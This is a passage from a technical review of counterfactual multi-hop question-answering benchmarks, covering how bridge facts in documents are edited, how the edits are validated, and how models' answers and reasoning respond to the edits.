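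6. It writes a short paragraph for each hop that appears only in a distractor chain, and these join the rewritten paragraphs to form the context.

Applied to the Salt Road question, the procedure might give these chains:

| Chain | Hop 1, from *The Salt Road* | Hop 2, from the person in hop 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | author: Mara Lind | country of birth: Norway |
| Replacement | author: Edda Quill | country of birth: Varnmark |
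| Distractor leaving at hop 1 | translator: Piet Sorrel | country of residence: Ostrel |
| Distractor leaving at hop 2 | author: Edda Quill | country of education: Belmora |

The distractors need three extra paragraphs here because the last chain shares its first hop with the replacement chain. An unbranched question with *N* hops needs up to *N(N + 1)/2* extra paragraphs, which is ten for four hops. Yun and colleagues intended longer questions to have more distractors, so chain length alone doesn't explain lower scores on those questions.

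In step 4, the model swaps names and may also change the syntax and narrative structure to make the passage coherent. This avoids many of the leftovers from string replacement, but the original and rewritten passages then differ in wording as well as in facts.

### CofCA: rewriting first, then asking new questions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) started from passages instead of questions to build *COFCA*, a benchmark that appeared at ICLR 2025. They took 300 Wikipedia passages, had a language model replace names, noun phrases and synonyms, and then translated the text into Chinese and back to vary the wording. People checked the grammar and searched the web to make sure the new facts weren't real. GPT-4 wrote one two-hop, one three-hop and one four-hop question for each passage, with sub-questions and answers, which people also checked.

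One original passage describes Radio City, India's first private FM station. The rewritten passage is about Permission, Africa's second public FM station. "New Media" becomes "Old Business", and the launch date changes from 3 July 2001 to 4 August 2002, but the new passage also gives 2008 as the year the station first launched, in a city called Hanwi. A fluent passage can therefore still contain inconsistent facts, and a question about the launch could have two answers.

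New questions also have no original answer to compare with. Wu and colleagues use 900 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue as a control group, but any gap in scores may partly reflect differences between the two sets of questions. Each new question comes from a single passage, so there may be no separate bridge document to edit. Yun and colleagues kept the MuSiQue questions partly to preserve the reasoning they require.

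### TKFQA: chains across tables, passages and graphs

*Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends edited chains beyond prose. Its dataset, TKFQA (August 2026), contains 10,130 questions based on 5,065 chains. Each chain runs through a Wikipedia table, a linked passage and part of the Wikidata knowledge graph.

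They edit the table first, replacing an entity in one row with another of the same category from the same column. In their example, London becomes the capital in the row for France. Each new entity determines where the next lookup starts, so they then edit the passage about London, replacing the United Kingdom with the USA. Finally, they collect the entities directly connected to the USA in Wikidata, choose one at random and swap it for another of the same category.

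Three language models each generate a question for the chain, and the researchers pick one at random. They do this from table to graph and from graph to table, so each chain produces two questions. They also review the chains, entity categories and answers by hand.

One of their test questions still contains an old fact in its text after the graph has been edited. The table links the athlete Chuhei Nambu to the men's pole vault, the passage names Bill Graber as the winner, and the edited graph gives Graber's country for sport as Saint Lucia, which is the expected answer. But both the passage and the question describe the winner as representing the United States. Whoever edits the graph also has to check the passage for the fact being replaced.

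### A whole chain or one bridge

CRiT-QA, CofCA and TKFQA all change several facts at once. Replacing a whole chain of facts prevents a model from relying on memorized answers. When Yun and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, the CRiT-QA questions without documents, it got none exactly right. But if a model answers "Varnmark" with the documents, it may have reached the country through the author or through a shortcut in the last paragraph. The distractors make that shortcut harder to use, but CRiT-QA has no paired version in which only the author changes.

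Changing one bridge fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact, but a model may still have memorized the original answer. To avoid this, an editor can first replace the whole chain with invented entities, then treat that version as the original and redirect one bridge within it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's artificial facts work this way.

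## Checking that the edited documents support the new answer and no other

A tester who expects the answer Peru will mark Norway wrong, so the expected answer must be correct before any model runs. The tester can list the requirements for a valid redirecting edit and check each one separately.

Let *S(D, x)* mean that a careful reader could establish *x* as the answer to the question from the documents *D*. Call the edited documents *D′*, the old answer *a* and the new answer *a′*. A valid redirecting edit meets three conditions:

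1. The original documents support only the old answer. *S(D, a)* is true, and *S(D, x)* is false for every other *x*.
2. The edited documents support only the new answer. *S(D′, a′)* is true, and *S(D′, x)* is false for every other *x*.
3. *D* and *D′* differ only in the edited fact and the words that depend on it.

The table applies them to the two-hop Salt Road question.

| Requirement | How the Salt Road documents meet it | An error that would break it |
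|---|---|---|
| *D* supports Norway | A names Lind and B gives Norway | B says only that Lind grew up in Norway |
| *D* does not support Peru | Nothing links the novel to Reyes | C calls Reyes the novel's co-author |
| *D′* supports Peru | A names Reyes and C gives Peru | C describes a different Tomas Reyes |
| *D′* does not support Norway | Nothing links the novel to Lind | A festival program still lists Lind as the author |
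| Nothing else changes | Only the name in A differs | The editor adds that Reyes wrote the book in Lima |

The two negative requirements also show that document A matters. B and C are the same in both versions. If they supported Norway without A, they would still support it after the edit. If they supported Peru without A, the original documents would support it too. When both requirements hold, B and C settle nothing by themselves, and the name in A decides the answer. (This assumes that adding a document never removes the support that others provide.)

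However, an edit to the final answer, such as changing Lind's country of birth to Kenya, can also meet all three conditions. The tester therefore has to check separately that the edited fact identifies a bridge entity.

### Many questions fail before anyone edits them

Condition 1 concerns the original dataset, and published datasets often fail to meet it. Chu and colleagues had two people check 1,300 questions from the held-out parts of three datasets, with a third person settling disagreements. They accepted a question only if it was clear and its documents supported the reference answer and no other. They rejected 434, or a third. In 165 of these, the documents contained relevant facts but did not establish a link between them. Another 155 questions were ambiguous or badly formed, 65 lacked a necessary fact, and 34 had documents that supported a different answer from the reference answer.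 The other 15 had conflicting evidence or more than one supported answer.

For a larger set of training questions, Chu and colleagues gave this job to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model receives the question, the documents and the reference answer, and picks out a set of supporting passages. It accepts the question if:

- the set contains at least two passages;
- the set is enough to establish the answer;
- the full context supports no other answer;
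- the passages outside the set do not establish the answer.

For the Salt Road question, the set would be A and B. C on its own must not support Norway. The model also rejects unclear questions, broken links between entities and very long answers.

| Dataset | Questions people accepted | Questions GPT-5.6 Sol accepted | Edits that later passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 278 of 300 (93%) | 1,841 of 2,000 (92%) | 1,622 |
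| HotpotQA | 333 of 400 (83%) | 2,608 of 6,000 (43%) | 1,862 |
| MuSiQue | 255 of 600 (43%) | 2,827 of 15,000 (19%) | 1,685 |
| Total | 866 of 1,300 (67%) | 7,276 of 23,000 (32%) | 5,169 |

The model accepted far fewer HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions than people did. This doesn't show that either was wrong, because the samples came from different parts of the datasets and the model had extra grounds for rejection. MuSiQue fared worst of the three datasets with both, which is unfortunate because its questions are the hardest to answer through a shortcut. The screening also changes what a test measures, because MuSiQue supplied 65% of the questions that entered the process but only 33% of the resulting edits, and those edits come from its cleanest questions.

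### Checking the edit with a language model

Chu and colleagues wanted the edits as training data, so each one comes with a written solution. GPT-5.6 Sol does most of the work:

1. It solves the original question in numbered steps, with one claim per step, using only the supporting passages.
2. It changes one claim in one passage. It then rewrites the solution from the first affected step onward and leaves the earlier steps exactly as they were.
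3. In a separate check, it receives the question, both sets of documents and both answers, but neither solution. It tests whether the edited documents support only the new answer and no longer support the old one, and whether the original documents fail to support the new one.
4. It compares the two solutions. The steps they share must have support in both sets of documents. The first step that differs must have support in its own set and none in the other. Each solution must also establish its own answer and not the other one.
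5. A program confirms that only one passage changed, that the solutions first differ at the recorded step, and that the answers are different.

In all, 5,169 edits passed, which is 22% of the 23,000 questions that entered the process.

Some of the tests in step 3 overlap. If the edited documents support only Peru, they cannot also support Norway, so a perfect checker would need only one question. But a language model makes mistakes, and the second question gives it another chance to catch them.

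The comparison in step 4 shows where the edit first changes the reasoning. In the Salt Road case, the original solution begins with "Mara Lind wrote *The Salt Road*" and the new one with "Tomas Reyes wrote *The Salt Road*". Each statement has support in only one version of the documents. Both versions support the next step of the new solution, that Reyes was born in Peru, because document C never changes. The rule therefore has to apply to the first differing step, not to every later one.

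If the editor had changed Lind's country of birth in B instead, the solutions would share their first step and differ at the second. The Paris-to-Berlin example from Chu and colleagues follows this pattern. Their procedure accepts a change to any claim that determines the answer, so only some of the 5,169 edits concern a bridge. A tester could find the bridge edits by comparing the solutions and keeping the cases where the first differing step names a new entity that a later step looks up.

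Each case also needed an edited question, and 2,852 cases remained after this step and a final round of checks. Chu and colleagues then drew 100 cases at random from each dataset, and two people inspected them without seeing the model's verdicts. The document edit was valid in 99 of the 2WikiMultiHopQA cases, 97 of the HotpotQA cases and 95 of the MuSiQue cases. Weighted by dataset size, the rate was 97.5%. A model that gives the expected answer on 95% of the MuSiQue edits may therefore have made no mistakes, since the other 5% could be faulty edits.

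The audit probably overstates the quality of the full set of 5,169, because the sample came only from cases that survived the final round. In that round, Chu and colleagues reapplied the same construction and verification criteria to 3,756 cases that had already passed, and 904 dropped out. The fault may have been in the edited question or solution rather than the edited document, but losing 24% of cases on a second pass suggests that one approval from a model is weak evidence that a case is valid.

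### Checking the edit with code

Han and colleagues use only code to validate their edits. Their program runs nine checks on the original, consistently renamed and broken versions of each context, and discards the whole case if any check fails.

| Purpose | Checks |
|---|---|
| Only the intended text changes | Q1: the question is identical in every version. Q2: the passages stay in the same positions. Q3: untouched passages are identical byte for byte. Q4: the later passage is identical in the renamed and broken versions. Q5: in the renamed version, the earlier passage differs from the original only by the replaced name. |
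| The names and the answer stay separate | Q6: the old and new names share no aliases. Q7: the answer appears the same number of times. |
| The question's wording gives no clue | Q8: each passage has the same word overlap with the question in every version. |
| The chain is in the intended state | Q9: the facts link up in the original and renamed versions, and not in the broken one. |

An older set of eight rules had filtered the candidates before these checks. It rejected 748 of the 6,944 MuSiQue training candidates, mostly for the two faults described earlier, which statistics on length and word overlap don't reveal. Of the rejected candidates, 487 had a bridge name inside the answer, as Oslo is in "the University of Oslo", and 172 had another passage that rebuilt the chain.

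Check Q8 accounts for all 125 rejections among the 463 test cases with real substitute names. The older rules missed the problem because the original and broken versions matched the question equally well, and the new name changed the overlap only in the renamed version. A monitor could then have told the renamed version from the original by its relevance to the question, which is the kind of cue the renamed version is meant to rule out. Control versions therefore need to be checked as carefully as the versions they control for. Q8 also rejected 185 candidates from 2WikiMultiHopQA.

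These checks were written for renamed and broken chains, but most of them suit redirecting edits too. Q7 should count both answers and confirm that Norway and Peru each appear as often after the edit as before. Q9 needs to be replaced with a check in which the program follows the edited facts from the novel to Reyes to Peru and confirms that no path still leads to Norway.

The code used for checking can be wrong. Han and colleagues wanted to keep questions that share documents in the same group, so that a classifier would not be tested on documents it had trained on. An early version of their program took the group from the start of each question's identifier, which records the number of hops. It produced 120 groups and no error message. The corrected program produced 18,534 groups, and the score of a classifier that used only surface features fell from 0.608 to 0.568.

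The nine checks also don't test whether a passage makes sense. "Amritsar, Illinois" would pass all of them because it exactly replaces one name with another. Han and colleagues did not have anyone read the edited passages, and they treat any oddness as part of the edit trace.

### Edits that are valid alone but conflict together

For MQuAKE, Zhong and colleagues derived each new answer from that question's edits alone. Researchers commonly test editing methods by loading the edits for hundreds or thousands of questions at once. In *MQuAKE-Remastered*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the answer labels under those conditions and found that many were no longer correct.

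Two of the questions depend on Helsinki's official language. The first asks who created the official language of the city where the politician Matti Vanhanen worked. Its edit changes Helsinki's official language from Finnish to Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented, so the expected answer is Tolkien. The second asks who created the official language of the city where the company Housemarque has its headquarters. Its edit says that William Shakespeare created Finnish, so the expected answer is Shakespeare. Each expected answer is correct when only that question's edit is loaded. When both are loaded, Helsinki's official language is Black Speech, so a system that correctly follows both edits will answer Tolkien to the second question and be marked wrong.

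*DeepEdit* (2024) had already reported such conflicts and offered a version of the dataset without the affected questions. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) gives another pair of conflicting edits, in which one question's edit makes Peter Green a citizen of Nigeria and another's moves Nigeria to North America.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues counted the conflicts with a program that flags an unedited hop in one question if an edit made for another question has the same subject and relation. The table gives the results for the 3,000-question version that most researchers use.

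| Questions whose edits are loaded | Edited questions affected | Unedited questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 of 100 | 2,013 of 2,900 |
| 1,000 | 265 of 1,000 | 1,772 of 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 619 of 2,000 | 910 of 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 998 of 3,000 | none left |

The unedited questions are affected most because many of them depend on a few common facts that were edited. If one question's edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan a citizen of the United States, an unedited question about the continent of his country is still labeled Asia. In a companion dataset of real changes over time, loading the edits for 100 questions affected 76% of all 1,868. These higher rates matter only when the tester also asks the unedited questions, which the original evaluation and most later ones did not do. For those evaluations, the relevant figure is the 33% of edited questions affected when all the edits are loaded.

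The audit found a different fault in 672 of the 3,000 questions, where every wording of the question left out part of the chain. One is worded "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?" when the chain concerns the religion of his employer. Such a question would not work as a test of bridge evidence, because an edit to Mohler's employer changes the label even though the question as worded doesn't depend on the employer. Direct contradictions were rare. Edits gave the Ford Mustang two new makers, Nintendo and Fiat, but this involved only three questions.

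Wrong labels lower scores most for the systems that follow edits best. Zhong, Lu and colleagues tested their own editing method, GWalk, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. With all 3,000 sets of edits loaded, its accuracy was 39.6% on the original data and 71.4% after they removed only the conflicts between edited questions. In a comparison using another small model and 1,000 sets of edits, fixing all the errors raised GWalk from 36.1% to 57.4%, while an older and weaker method, MeLLo, stayed at about 14%, so the errors had obscured much of the difference between the two methods.

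One remedy is to remove, for each question, any edits made for other questions that touch its hops. This removes at most one edit per hop, but it works only for methods that store edits outside the model's weights. MQuAKE also has an official corrected version, which resolves the conflicts between edited questions, but 633 of its questions still have incomplete wording.

Edits made for different questions can conflict when a tester puts all the edited documents into one collection for a retriever to search. Suppose an edit for one question makes Reyes the author of *The Salt Road*, and the expected answer is his country of birth, Peru. If an edit for another question changes his country of birth in document C to Chile, the first question's expected answer is wrong. Most tests with edited documents avoid this problem by giving each question its own context.

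### Choosing between code, models and people

Code is the best tool for exact checks, such as whether two passages are identical or whether a chain of triples still links up, and it can check every case with very little effort. But it finds only what somebody has written down as a string or a triple. A search for Mara Lind's name will miss "the Norwegian-born author of *The Salt Road*", which still supports the old answer. Zhong, Lu and colleagues ran into this limit when they looked for incomplete questions. Their program searched each question for synonyms of the relations in its chain, but no list of synonyms is complete, so they had to read some of the flagged questions themselves.

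A language model can recognize the Norwegian-born author, but it may repeat its own mistakes when it checks edits it wrote. Chu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to write, screen and verify their edits. To reduce the risk, they had the model check support for the two answers without seeing either solution, so a persuasive solution could not influence it. This doesn't help if the model misreads the documents in the same way both times. If it takes "Reyes made his home in Peru" to mean that he was born there, it could write an edit that depends on this misreading and then approve it. A checker from a different developer would probably share fewer of these errors.

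People do not share the model's errors in this way, but they are slow and disagree with each other. The two people who screened the 1,300 original questions agreed on 97% of those from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 86% of those from MuSiQue. Human checking therefore works best on a random sample, after code has tested every case and a model has read the ones that remain. The sample should include some rejected edits. Chu and colleagues audited only accepted edits, which shows how many bad ones got through but not how many good ones the model rejected.

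### The closed-book filter

Even a valid edit can give a result that is hard to interpret if the model can produce the original answer from memory. Suppose *The Salt Road* were a real and famous novel, and a model kept answering Norway after the edit to A. It might have failed to connect A with C, or it might have connected them and still answered from memory. The tester removes such cases in advance with the closed-book filter, which drops every question the model answers correctly without any documents.

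Han and colleagues ran this filter with Qwen3.8-27B, the open-weight model behind most of the systems they tested. They counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer. The model answered 3.5% of their MuSiQue test questions correctly, and removing these reduced the set from 463 cases to 447. The filter reduced a larger HotpotQA set from 2,453 cases to 2,276.

This matching rule is lenient, which suits a filter because wrongly dropping a question does little harm. It can still wrongly keep or drop questions. If the reference answer is "the Netherlands" and the model replies "Holland", the question stays in. If the reference answer is "no", a simple search for those letters would count "I do not know" as correct and drop the question.

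Other gaps come from what the filter asks and which model it asks:

- **Other models may know more.** Han and colleagues also tested judges from other model families on the same questions, without filtering for what those models knew. Since larger models tend to recall more, a filter run on a smaller model cannot stand in for one run on the model under test.
- **The model may know only part of the chain.** It may remember who wrote a book without remembering where that person was born. It then fails the closed-book question, stays in the test, and can still ignore document A.
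- **The model may know the new facts.** The filter tests the original question and not the edited one, so it doesn't catch a model that recalls facts about a real substitute.

The tester can narrow the last two gaps by asking about each hop separately, including the hops that follow from the new entity. The tester doesn't need to do this for any hop where an invented name replaces the subject.

Filtering removes well-known facts, where a model is most likely to answer from memory instead of the documents, so the flip-to-target rate may be higher on the remaining questions than on the full set. Testers who want to know whether a model will follow a document that contradicts its memory need the removed questions too, and should report results for the removed and remaining questions separately.

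## Whether models' answers follow an edited bridge document

Once the edits have been found valid, the tester runs the system on the original and edited documents and compares its answers. For example, the context for the two-hop Salt Road question might also give the countries of birth of five other people, none of whom was born in Norway or Peru. After the redirecting edit to document A, the system can give the expected answer (Peru), keep the old answer (Norway), give another answer (such as Chile) or decline to answer.

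### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a tester has 250 questions of this kind, and two systems each answer 200 of them correctly from the original documents. The table shows their answers to those 200 after the edit.

| Answer after the edit | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | 120 | 120 |
| Old answer | 44 | 8 |
| Another answer | 24 | 52 |
| No answer | 12 | 20 |
| **Flip-to-target rate** | **60%** | **60%** |
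| **Rate of any change** | **78%** | **96%** |

System 2 looks much more responsive to the documents than System 1 when any change of answer is counted, but it gave the expected answer no more often.

Accuracy covers all 250 questions. Suppose System 1 also gives the expected answer to 15 of the 50 questions it got wrong before the edit. Its accuracy then falls from 80% on the original documents to 54% (135 of 250) on the edited ones. This 26-point drop doesn't show whether the system kept its old answers or gave new wrong ones.

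With 200 questions, a 60% rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so small differences between systems mean little. The tester should also run the consistently renamed version, in which the correct answer is still Norway. If System 1 changes its answer on 10 of the 200 renamed cases, some of its 80 misses after the redirecting edit probably come from general instability.

### Interpreting each outcome

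If a model gives the answer expected after the edit, that is good evidence that the name in A affected the result, provided the context offers enough other candidate answers. The ProsQA questions that Jin and colleagues used name only two candidates, so the flip-to-target rate there is close to the rate at which the answer changes at all.

The expected answer also doesn't show how the model got from Reyes to Peru, since it could have remembered a real author's country of birth. Kehelella and Dutta note similarly that when a single passage is edited, a model may give the intended answer even if the passage contributed little to it. They therefore also measure how strongly the passage contributes to the model's prediction. For a bridge edit, the tester could delete document C and check whether the model stops answering Peru.

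A model that keeps the old answer may have relied on memory or on a shortcut to Norway that bypasses document A. It may also have read document A and rejected it as implausible, so the old answer is clearly wrong only if the prompt restricts the model to the documents, as Yun and colleagues' prompts do. If the entities are invented, a shortcut or a misreading is the more likely cause.

Other answers need closer checking, because the system may have stopped one hop short ("Tomas Reyes"), followed the wrong person ("Chile") or worded the expected answer differently ("the Republic of Peru").

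Declining to answer is a mistake here because the edited documents support the answer "Peru". But models differ in how readily they decline. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 39 open-weight models the same questions with sufficient and insufficient contexts. On multi-hop questions with sufficient contexts, Olmo-3-7B declined 52.6% of the time, while Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning off declined 4.4% of the time. When the context was insufficient, Qwen3.6-27B still answered 41.3% of the questions with reasoning off and 79.1% with reasoning on. A low refusal rate may therefore reflect a tendency to answer regardless of the evidence.

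Counterfactual content can also make a model decline to answer more often. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B declined 13.9% of the time when a sufficient context was original and 45.8% when it was counterfactual.

### CRiT-QA: scores after replacing the whole chain

Yun and colleagues compared two models on CRiT-QA under four conditions, scoring an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

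| Context | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original supporting passages | 59.08% | 34.96% |
| Counterfactual passages | 50.86% | 24.77% |
| Counterfactual passages and distractors | 47.74% | 19.30% |
| No documents | 0% | 0% |

Replacing the facts lowered Gemini's score by 8 points (14% of its original score) and Qwen's by 10 points (29%). Both models date from 2025 or earlier.

The zeros don't rule out that memory played a part when the documents were present, because a model that gave the original answer from memory would also get no credit.

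Scores generally fall on longer questions, which also have more distractors:

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.89% | 45.13% | 40.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.52% | 39.74% | 31.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.56% | 38.29% | 31.36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.80% | 16.97% | 12.84% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.88% | 15.53% | 7.41% |

Yun and colleagues give two overall scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro with distractors, 44.27% in the main comparison and 47.74% in the comparison of conditions. Its scores by number of hops are all below 47.74%, so they can't average to that, but they are consistent with 44.27%. If the lower figure is right, the distractors lowered Gemini's score by 6.6 points instead of 3.1.

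Failed hops probably don't explain all the errors. If each hop succeeded independently, Gemini's two-hop score would imply a success rate of about 67% per hop. Its four-hop score would then be about 20%, half of what it achieved. Gemini also missed 41% of the questions when it had only the original supporting passages. Strict matching accounts for some of those misses, since Gemini's F1 score was 74, and faulty MuSiQue questions may account for others.

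### CofCA: correct answers with wrong intermediate steps

Wu and colleagues found a similar gap with models from 2024 and earlier. GPT-4 exactly matched 57% to 70% of the reference answers on samples from the three standard datasets. On CofCA's rewritten passages, it matched 53.1% on two-hop questions, 44.5% on three-hop questions and 42.3% on four-hop questions. OpenAI's o1-preview scored higher throughout, but it also did worse on CofCA, matching 51% to 59% compared with 64% to 72% on the standard datasets.

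These comparisons use different questions, so Wu and colleagues also measured GPT-4's score after each stage of rewriting on another 300 HotpotQA passages. It fell from 71.4% on the original data to 65.6% after they replaced names and other key terms, and to 63.5% after they also translated the text into Chinese and back. Translation should not change the facts, so about a quarter of the total fall seems to come from changes in wording. This comparison is also imperfect, because they wrote new questions for the rewritten passages.

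CofCA also includes sub-questions with their own answers. The table shows how often the models' final answers agreed with their sub-answers on the two-hop questions.

| Result | o1-preview | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer and both sub-answers correct | 45.2% | 36.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% |
| Final answer correct, at least one sub-answer wrong | 8.9% | 8.0% | 17.7% | 23.9% |
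| Both sub-answers correct, final answer wrong | 9.8% | 12.3% | 9.3% | 9.0% |

About one in six of o1-preview's correct final answers came with a wrong sub-answer, compared with three in five of Gemini Pro's. Wu and colleagues conclude that models often bypass the correct reasoning chain, so their final scores overstate how well they reason.

Some of these cases may have other causes. Wu and colleagues point out that exact matching marks "Messi" wrong if the reference is "Lionel Messi". In a bridge question, the second sub-answer is also the final answer, so a model that gets only one of them right has either answered inconsistently or been scored incorrectly. A wrong first sub-answer with everything after it correct best fits a shortcut. This happened on 5.7% of the questions for GPT-4 and 4.9% for o1-preview.

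### TKFQA: chains across tables, text and graphs

Chu, Liu and colleagues tested 14 models on TKFQA. They scored the final answer by exact match, then compared the entities in each model's written reasoning with those in the reference chain. The table gives averages over all six orders in which the three sources can appear.

| Model | Final answer | Reasoning chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.2% | 65.1% |
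| o3 | 85.0% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3% | 20.5% |

Every model scored higher on answers than on chains. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash named a wrong intermediate entity and still gave the correct final answer. Grok 4.3 answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5 but scored 18 points lower on chains. It may have reached the answers another way, or it may have used the right entities without stating them all.

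The order of the sources also affected Qwen3-8B's answer score, which ranged from 44.6% to 54.4%. A tester should therefore keep the documents in the same order before and after an edit, because reordering them could account for some of the changed answers.

Training made a larger difference. After Chu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on TKFQA's training questions, its answer score rose from 49.3% to 90.7%, above every model that had not been trained on them. Small models may be able to learn to follow such chains, but Qwen3-8B may also have learned patterns in how the researchers built the questions.

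### What could cause the lower scores

The drops on CRiT-QA and CofCA don't measure the share of questions on which a model ignores the documents, because a model can score lower on counterfactual text even if it never answers from memory instead of the documents.

Suppose a model can work out 50% of the answers from the documents in either version. On the original version, it also remembers the answers to 18% of the questions it can't work out, so it scores 59%. On the counterfactual version, those remembered answers are wrong, so it scores 50%. These scores almost exactly match Gemini's on CRiT-QA, yet this hypothetical model follows the documents equally well in both versions.

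Several other causes could produce the same drop, and each needs its own control:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would help isolate it |
|---|---|
| Memory no longer fills gaps | Use the closed-book filter, or start from documents with invented entities |
| Memory overrides the documents | Count how often the model gives the old answer |
| The rewritten text is harder to read | Have the same model rewrite the original passages without changing the facts |
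| The model fails to connect the facts | Ask about each hop separately, then ask the full question |

None of these comparisons shows whether the answer depends on one particular bridge fact, because that would require editing only that fact. TKFQA has no unedited version, so its scores can't be used to measure a drop.

### Tests that change one hop

Several datasets come closer to editing a single bridge fact. *Context-DPO* (2024) introduced ConFiQA. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) describes it as having one multi-hop part with a single counterfactual and another with several. The single-counterfactual part pairs original and counterfactual contexts and labels the reasoning path as triples, so a tester could select the cases where the changed fact is a bridge.

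*Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses 1,000 examples from this part. It could make at most 356 of them counterfactual without conflicts. MQuAKE had the same problem when testers loaded many edits together.

*MIRAGE* (November 2026) has an "Edit-hop" method in which Gemini 2.5 changes intermediate entities in a multi-hop chain, for example by relocating them. Like a change to Lind's country of birth, relocating an entity edits a bridge in a longer question but the answer itself in a two-hop question, so the two cases need separate scores.

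In one of their control tests, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran Qwen3-4B on a prompt with one altered fact and saved its internal activations at the new entity's name. They inserted these at the matching place in a run on the original prompt and let the model regenerate its reasoning and answer. The answer changed to the expected one in 83% of cases.

This result comes from a small model reading lists of artificial facts, and inserting activations is not quite the same as editing the text. The 83% figure also combines bridge edits with edits to the final answer. Across the full dataset, 250 of the 1,000 altered facts are at the last hop, where the model only has to report the new entity. Published flip-to-target rates for single bridge edits seem to come mainly from small models and artificial text, so the rates for the strongest models of late 2026 on realistic documents remain an open question.

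The benchmark from Zhang and colleagues gives indirect evidence about newer models. It measures how often a model answers when the context is sufficient and declines when it is not, and then how often the answer is also correct. The table compares results for original and counterfactual contexts.

| Model | Original: right decision | Original: right answer too | Counterfactual: right decision | Counterfactual: right answer too |
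|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 71.4% | 67.4% | 67.3% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 51.8% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 25.9% |

The models decided when to answer almost as well with counterfactual contexts as with the original ones, but their answers were wrong far more often. For Gemma 4, the gap between its scores for deciding when to answer and for answering correctly grew from 5 points to 35. These scores don't separate answers that were correct before the edit from other wrong answers, so answering from memory is a plausible explanation but not the only one.

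It's also unclear whether larger models follow documents less. *Context-DPO* reported that larger models tended to be less faithful to the context, but cautioned that this needed more testing. The newer results don't show a clear decline. On counterfactual contexts with reasoning off, the share of Qwen3.5 cases with both a right decision and a right answer rose from 30.2% at 0.8 billion parameters to 39.6% at 9 billion, then fell to 37.0% at 27 billion.

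### Removing or replacing a document

Removal is easier than redirection because the tester doesn't need to find a new entity or work out a new answer. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) retrieved five passages for each question and changed one, preferably a supporting passage that the model said it had used. It removed the passage, replaced it with a related one that did not support the answer, or added a second copy.

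| Questions answered correctly | Original | Passage removed | Passage replaced | Passage duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 54.0% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | 69.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 67.0% |

Removal and replacement had similar effects, so a shorter context is unlikely to explain most of the drop in accuracy. GPT-5.2 still answered 48% of the questions correctly without the chosen passage. Those answers may have come from its training or from the other passages, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

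Jain and Vedam also removed the two supporting passages from 51 HotpotQA questions, separately and together. Qwen3-8B's F1 score fell by 0.205 on average without the first passage, 0.186 without the second and 0.493 without both. They interpret the much larger drop from removing both as evidence that the passages interact.

Individual questions differ more than the averages show. For each question, Jain and Vedam compared removing both passages with whichever single removal did more damage. Removing both lowered the score by only 0.046 more on average, so the more damaging single removal lowered it by about 0.447. The average drops from the two single removals add up to only 0.391, so removing the less important passage did no harm on average.

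If a question needs both passages, removing either one should harm the answer about as much as removing both. The CUE-R results suggest that many of these questions depended mainly on one passage, which fits the shortcuts that Min and colleagues found in HotpotQA. In 13.7% of the questions, removing either passage alone did no harm but removing both did, so either passage was enough.

In *Rethinking the Reranker*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer from retrieved documents, tested it on HotpotQA, then repeated each question without the documents it had cited. Its exact-match score fell from 38.8% to 12.2%. With only the cited documents, it scored 38.5%.

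The cited documents were therefore nearly sufficient for this model's performance. But the test is weak evidence of whether the model connects facts across documents, because it removes the bridge document along with any cited document that states the final answer. The drop was also almost the same on Natural Questions, a single-hop dataset (26.5 points, against 26.6 on HotpotQA).

When a model runs its own searches, removing a bridge document can also change what it retrieves later, because the model can take an entity from that document and use it in its next query (*Bridge Evidence*, 2026).

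Knowing which new answer an edit should produce helps show whether a model relies on the bridge document or was just confused by the edit. In the worked example, System 1 gave 144 answers other than the old one, and 120 of them were the expected new answer. If the edit had merely confused the system and it had picked at random from the six other countries in each context, about 24 would have been the expected answer. Removing document A could not provide this evidence, because it leaves no new answer to predict.

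## Whether intermediate reasoning steps carry the change to the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. After the redirecting edit to document A, a model might write "The author is Tomas Reyes. Reyes was born in Peru" and then answer Peru. These steps carried the change to the answer only if the edit changed what the model wrote (the document-to-step link) and what the model wrote changed the answer (the step-to-answer link).

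Either link can fail while the other holds:

| People and places in the steps | Answer | Document-to-step link | Step-to-answer link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes, Peru | Peru | holds | may hold |
| Reyes, Peru | Norway | holds | fails |
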